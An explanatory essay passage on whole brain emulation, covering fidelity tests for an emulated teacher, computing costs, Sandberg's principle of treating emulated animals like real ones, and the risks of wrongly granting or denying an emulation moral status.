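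An influential 2008 plan for brain emulation considered eleven levels of detail, from whole populations of neurons down to single molecules. A model can divide each neuron into thousands of electrical compartments or only a few. It also has to advance time in small steps. Halving the step roughly doubles the computation, but steps that are too long can make simulated neurons fire in unison when real ones would not.

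These choices could affect the teacher. If the software misses some of the connections between her neurons, she may lose memories. Her working memory may also change if the model leaves out an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, since variants of that enzyme's gene are associated with differences in working memory.

The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, a common type of AI processor, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At the low end, running it continuously for a year would cost about $175 million. If simulating the brain in shorter time steps doubled that cost, the builder would want to know whether the shorter steps made any difference to the emulated person.

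Linssen and Koene suggest two groups of tests. The first compares activity in the network, such as how often and how regularly neurons fire, which neurons fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. The second uses standard psychological tests of memory, language, planning and other abilities, along with questions about personal memories and tests of professional skill.

The aim is to match the original, not to get a high score. An emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Suppose the teacher and two versions of her emulation got these results:

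| Test | Teacher | Version (a) | Version (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting letters that repeat after two steps | 80% | 79% | 95% |
| Naming 100 former pupils from photographs | 62 | 58 | 31 |
| Extra time to name the ink when "red" is in green | 0.12 s | 0.12 s | 0.11 s |

Version (b) has a better working memory than the teacher, which counts against it as a copy. Whether it is good enough depends on how much weight each test gets. Her family might care most about the pupils and hardly at all about the letters. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that there is no agreed set of tests or passing score, and that people will make different trade-offs. They also expect that uploading itself could change someone's personality, so they suggest testing the emulation straight afterwards.

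The proposal is a sensible way to decide whether an extra detail helps memory or skill enough to justify including it. Linssen and Koene consider even a thorough set of tests necessary but not sufficient for fidelity. Passing the tests would leave even more doubt about consciousness, because a successful version (c) of the whole brain would pass every behavioural test by design, whether or not it felt anything. It could fail the network tests, but if those were strict, version (b) might fail too, because its neurons have no one-to-one match with hers. We would already need a theory of consciousness to know which mismatches matter for experience.

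Linssen and Koene include some tests from consciousness research, such as detecting a break in a larger pattern of tones. These would be useful evidence if nobody had tuned the emulation to pass them. If the builder adjusts the model until it gives the expected response, the response shows mainly that the adjustment worked. Hiding some tests from the builder until the end would reduce this problem but not solve it.

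### Treating emulated animals like real ones

Builders will probably emulate animals before people, so they will have to decide how to treat an emulation before anyone can say whether it feels anything. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging the treatment of virtual animals. Sandberg advises treating an emulation as though it might have every mental property of the animal it copies (quoted in BioEdge, *Great suffering software!*).

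If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, researchers should treat pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse as cruel too. Sandberg called this approach "better safe than sorry" in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, because people are unlikely to agree on whether software can suffer. Researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out the pain system.

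The principle has different consequences for the three animals:

- An emulated crow should get the care that a laboratory crow gets. Repeating the grey-square task with simulated mealworms would be fine, but keeping the crow hungry or frightened would need the same justification as in a living bird.
- An emulated octopus should not receive simulated acid without a good reason and pain relief. Blocking the signals only where they enter the central brain would not protect an arm that could feel pain by itself. An emulation of the central brain alone would also leave out about 90% of the animal's neurons, so the analogy with a whole octopus would be much weaker.
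- An emulated bee should get at least the care we owe a real one. That may be more than real bees usually receive, since few rules protect them in research. A laboratory could also run a million copies. If each had a 1% chance of feeling pain, a painful experiment would harm 10,000 bees on average, although either all of the copies or none of them would probably feel it.

The principle depends on the emulation being faithful. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes Sandberg's definition, which requires the software to have essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain. Version (a) of a crow would meet it, and version (b) might, depending on how finely we describe the structure. Today's fly models don't meet it, and neither would a program that only imitates a crow's behaviour.

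### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose an inspector examines the teacher's emulation, finds an unlayered network where her prefrontal cortex should be, and concludes that the emulation isn't conscious. The same reasoning would also have ruled out crows. If the emulation is conscious, this would be a serious mistake, because the owner could then edit, copy or erase it without asking. Sandberg has raised this danger, and io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes how an emulation without legal protection could be open to "destructive editing".

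Chomanski compares an emulation's dependence on its owner to a small child's, except that the dependence could last for the emulation's whole existence and the emulation might have an adult's mind. Other people would control its hardware, its surroundings and even its moods, and it could not have agreed to this in advance. Chomanski concludes that institutions which stop people from abusing this power matter more than individual owners' good intentions. Even well-meant changes could do harm. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that aligning AI systems, or shaping their aims and behaviour to suit people, is likely to wrong any that deserve moral consideration. Editing the teacher to make her more obedient would be an obvious example.

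The opposite mistake is to grant moral status to a program that only imitates a person. This could use up money and care that conscious beings need. Sandberg worries about a growing number of damaged emulations that nobody is allowed to switch off or able to cure. If emulations could also vote, someone could win an election by making copies of them.

The teacher herself could be harmed most. Scanning her brain in enough detail would probably destroy it, and Sandberg compares this to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a blog post about *Everything and More*, also says that an emulation cannot make anyone immortal if it is not conscious. If the teacher agreed to the scan because an earlier emulation had seemed convincing, she might die and leave behind a program that was not conscious but still thanked her family for their support, so they would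 see no reason to grieve.

The amount of evidence we need therefore depends on the decision. A modest chance that an emulation can suffer is enough reason to give it virtual painkillers, which would take little effort. We should want much better evidence that an emulation would be conscious before destroying a living brain to make it, and the teacher would also want to know that the emulation would be her.
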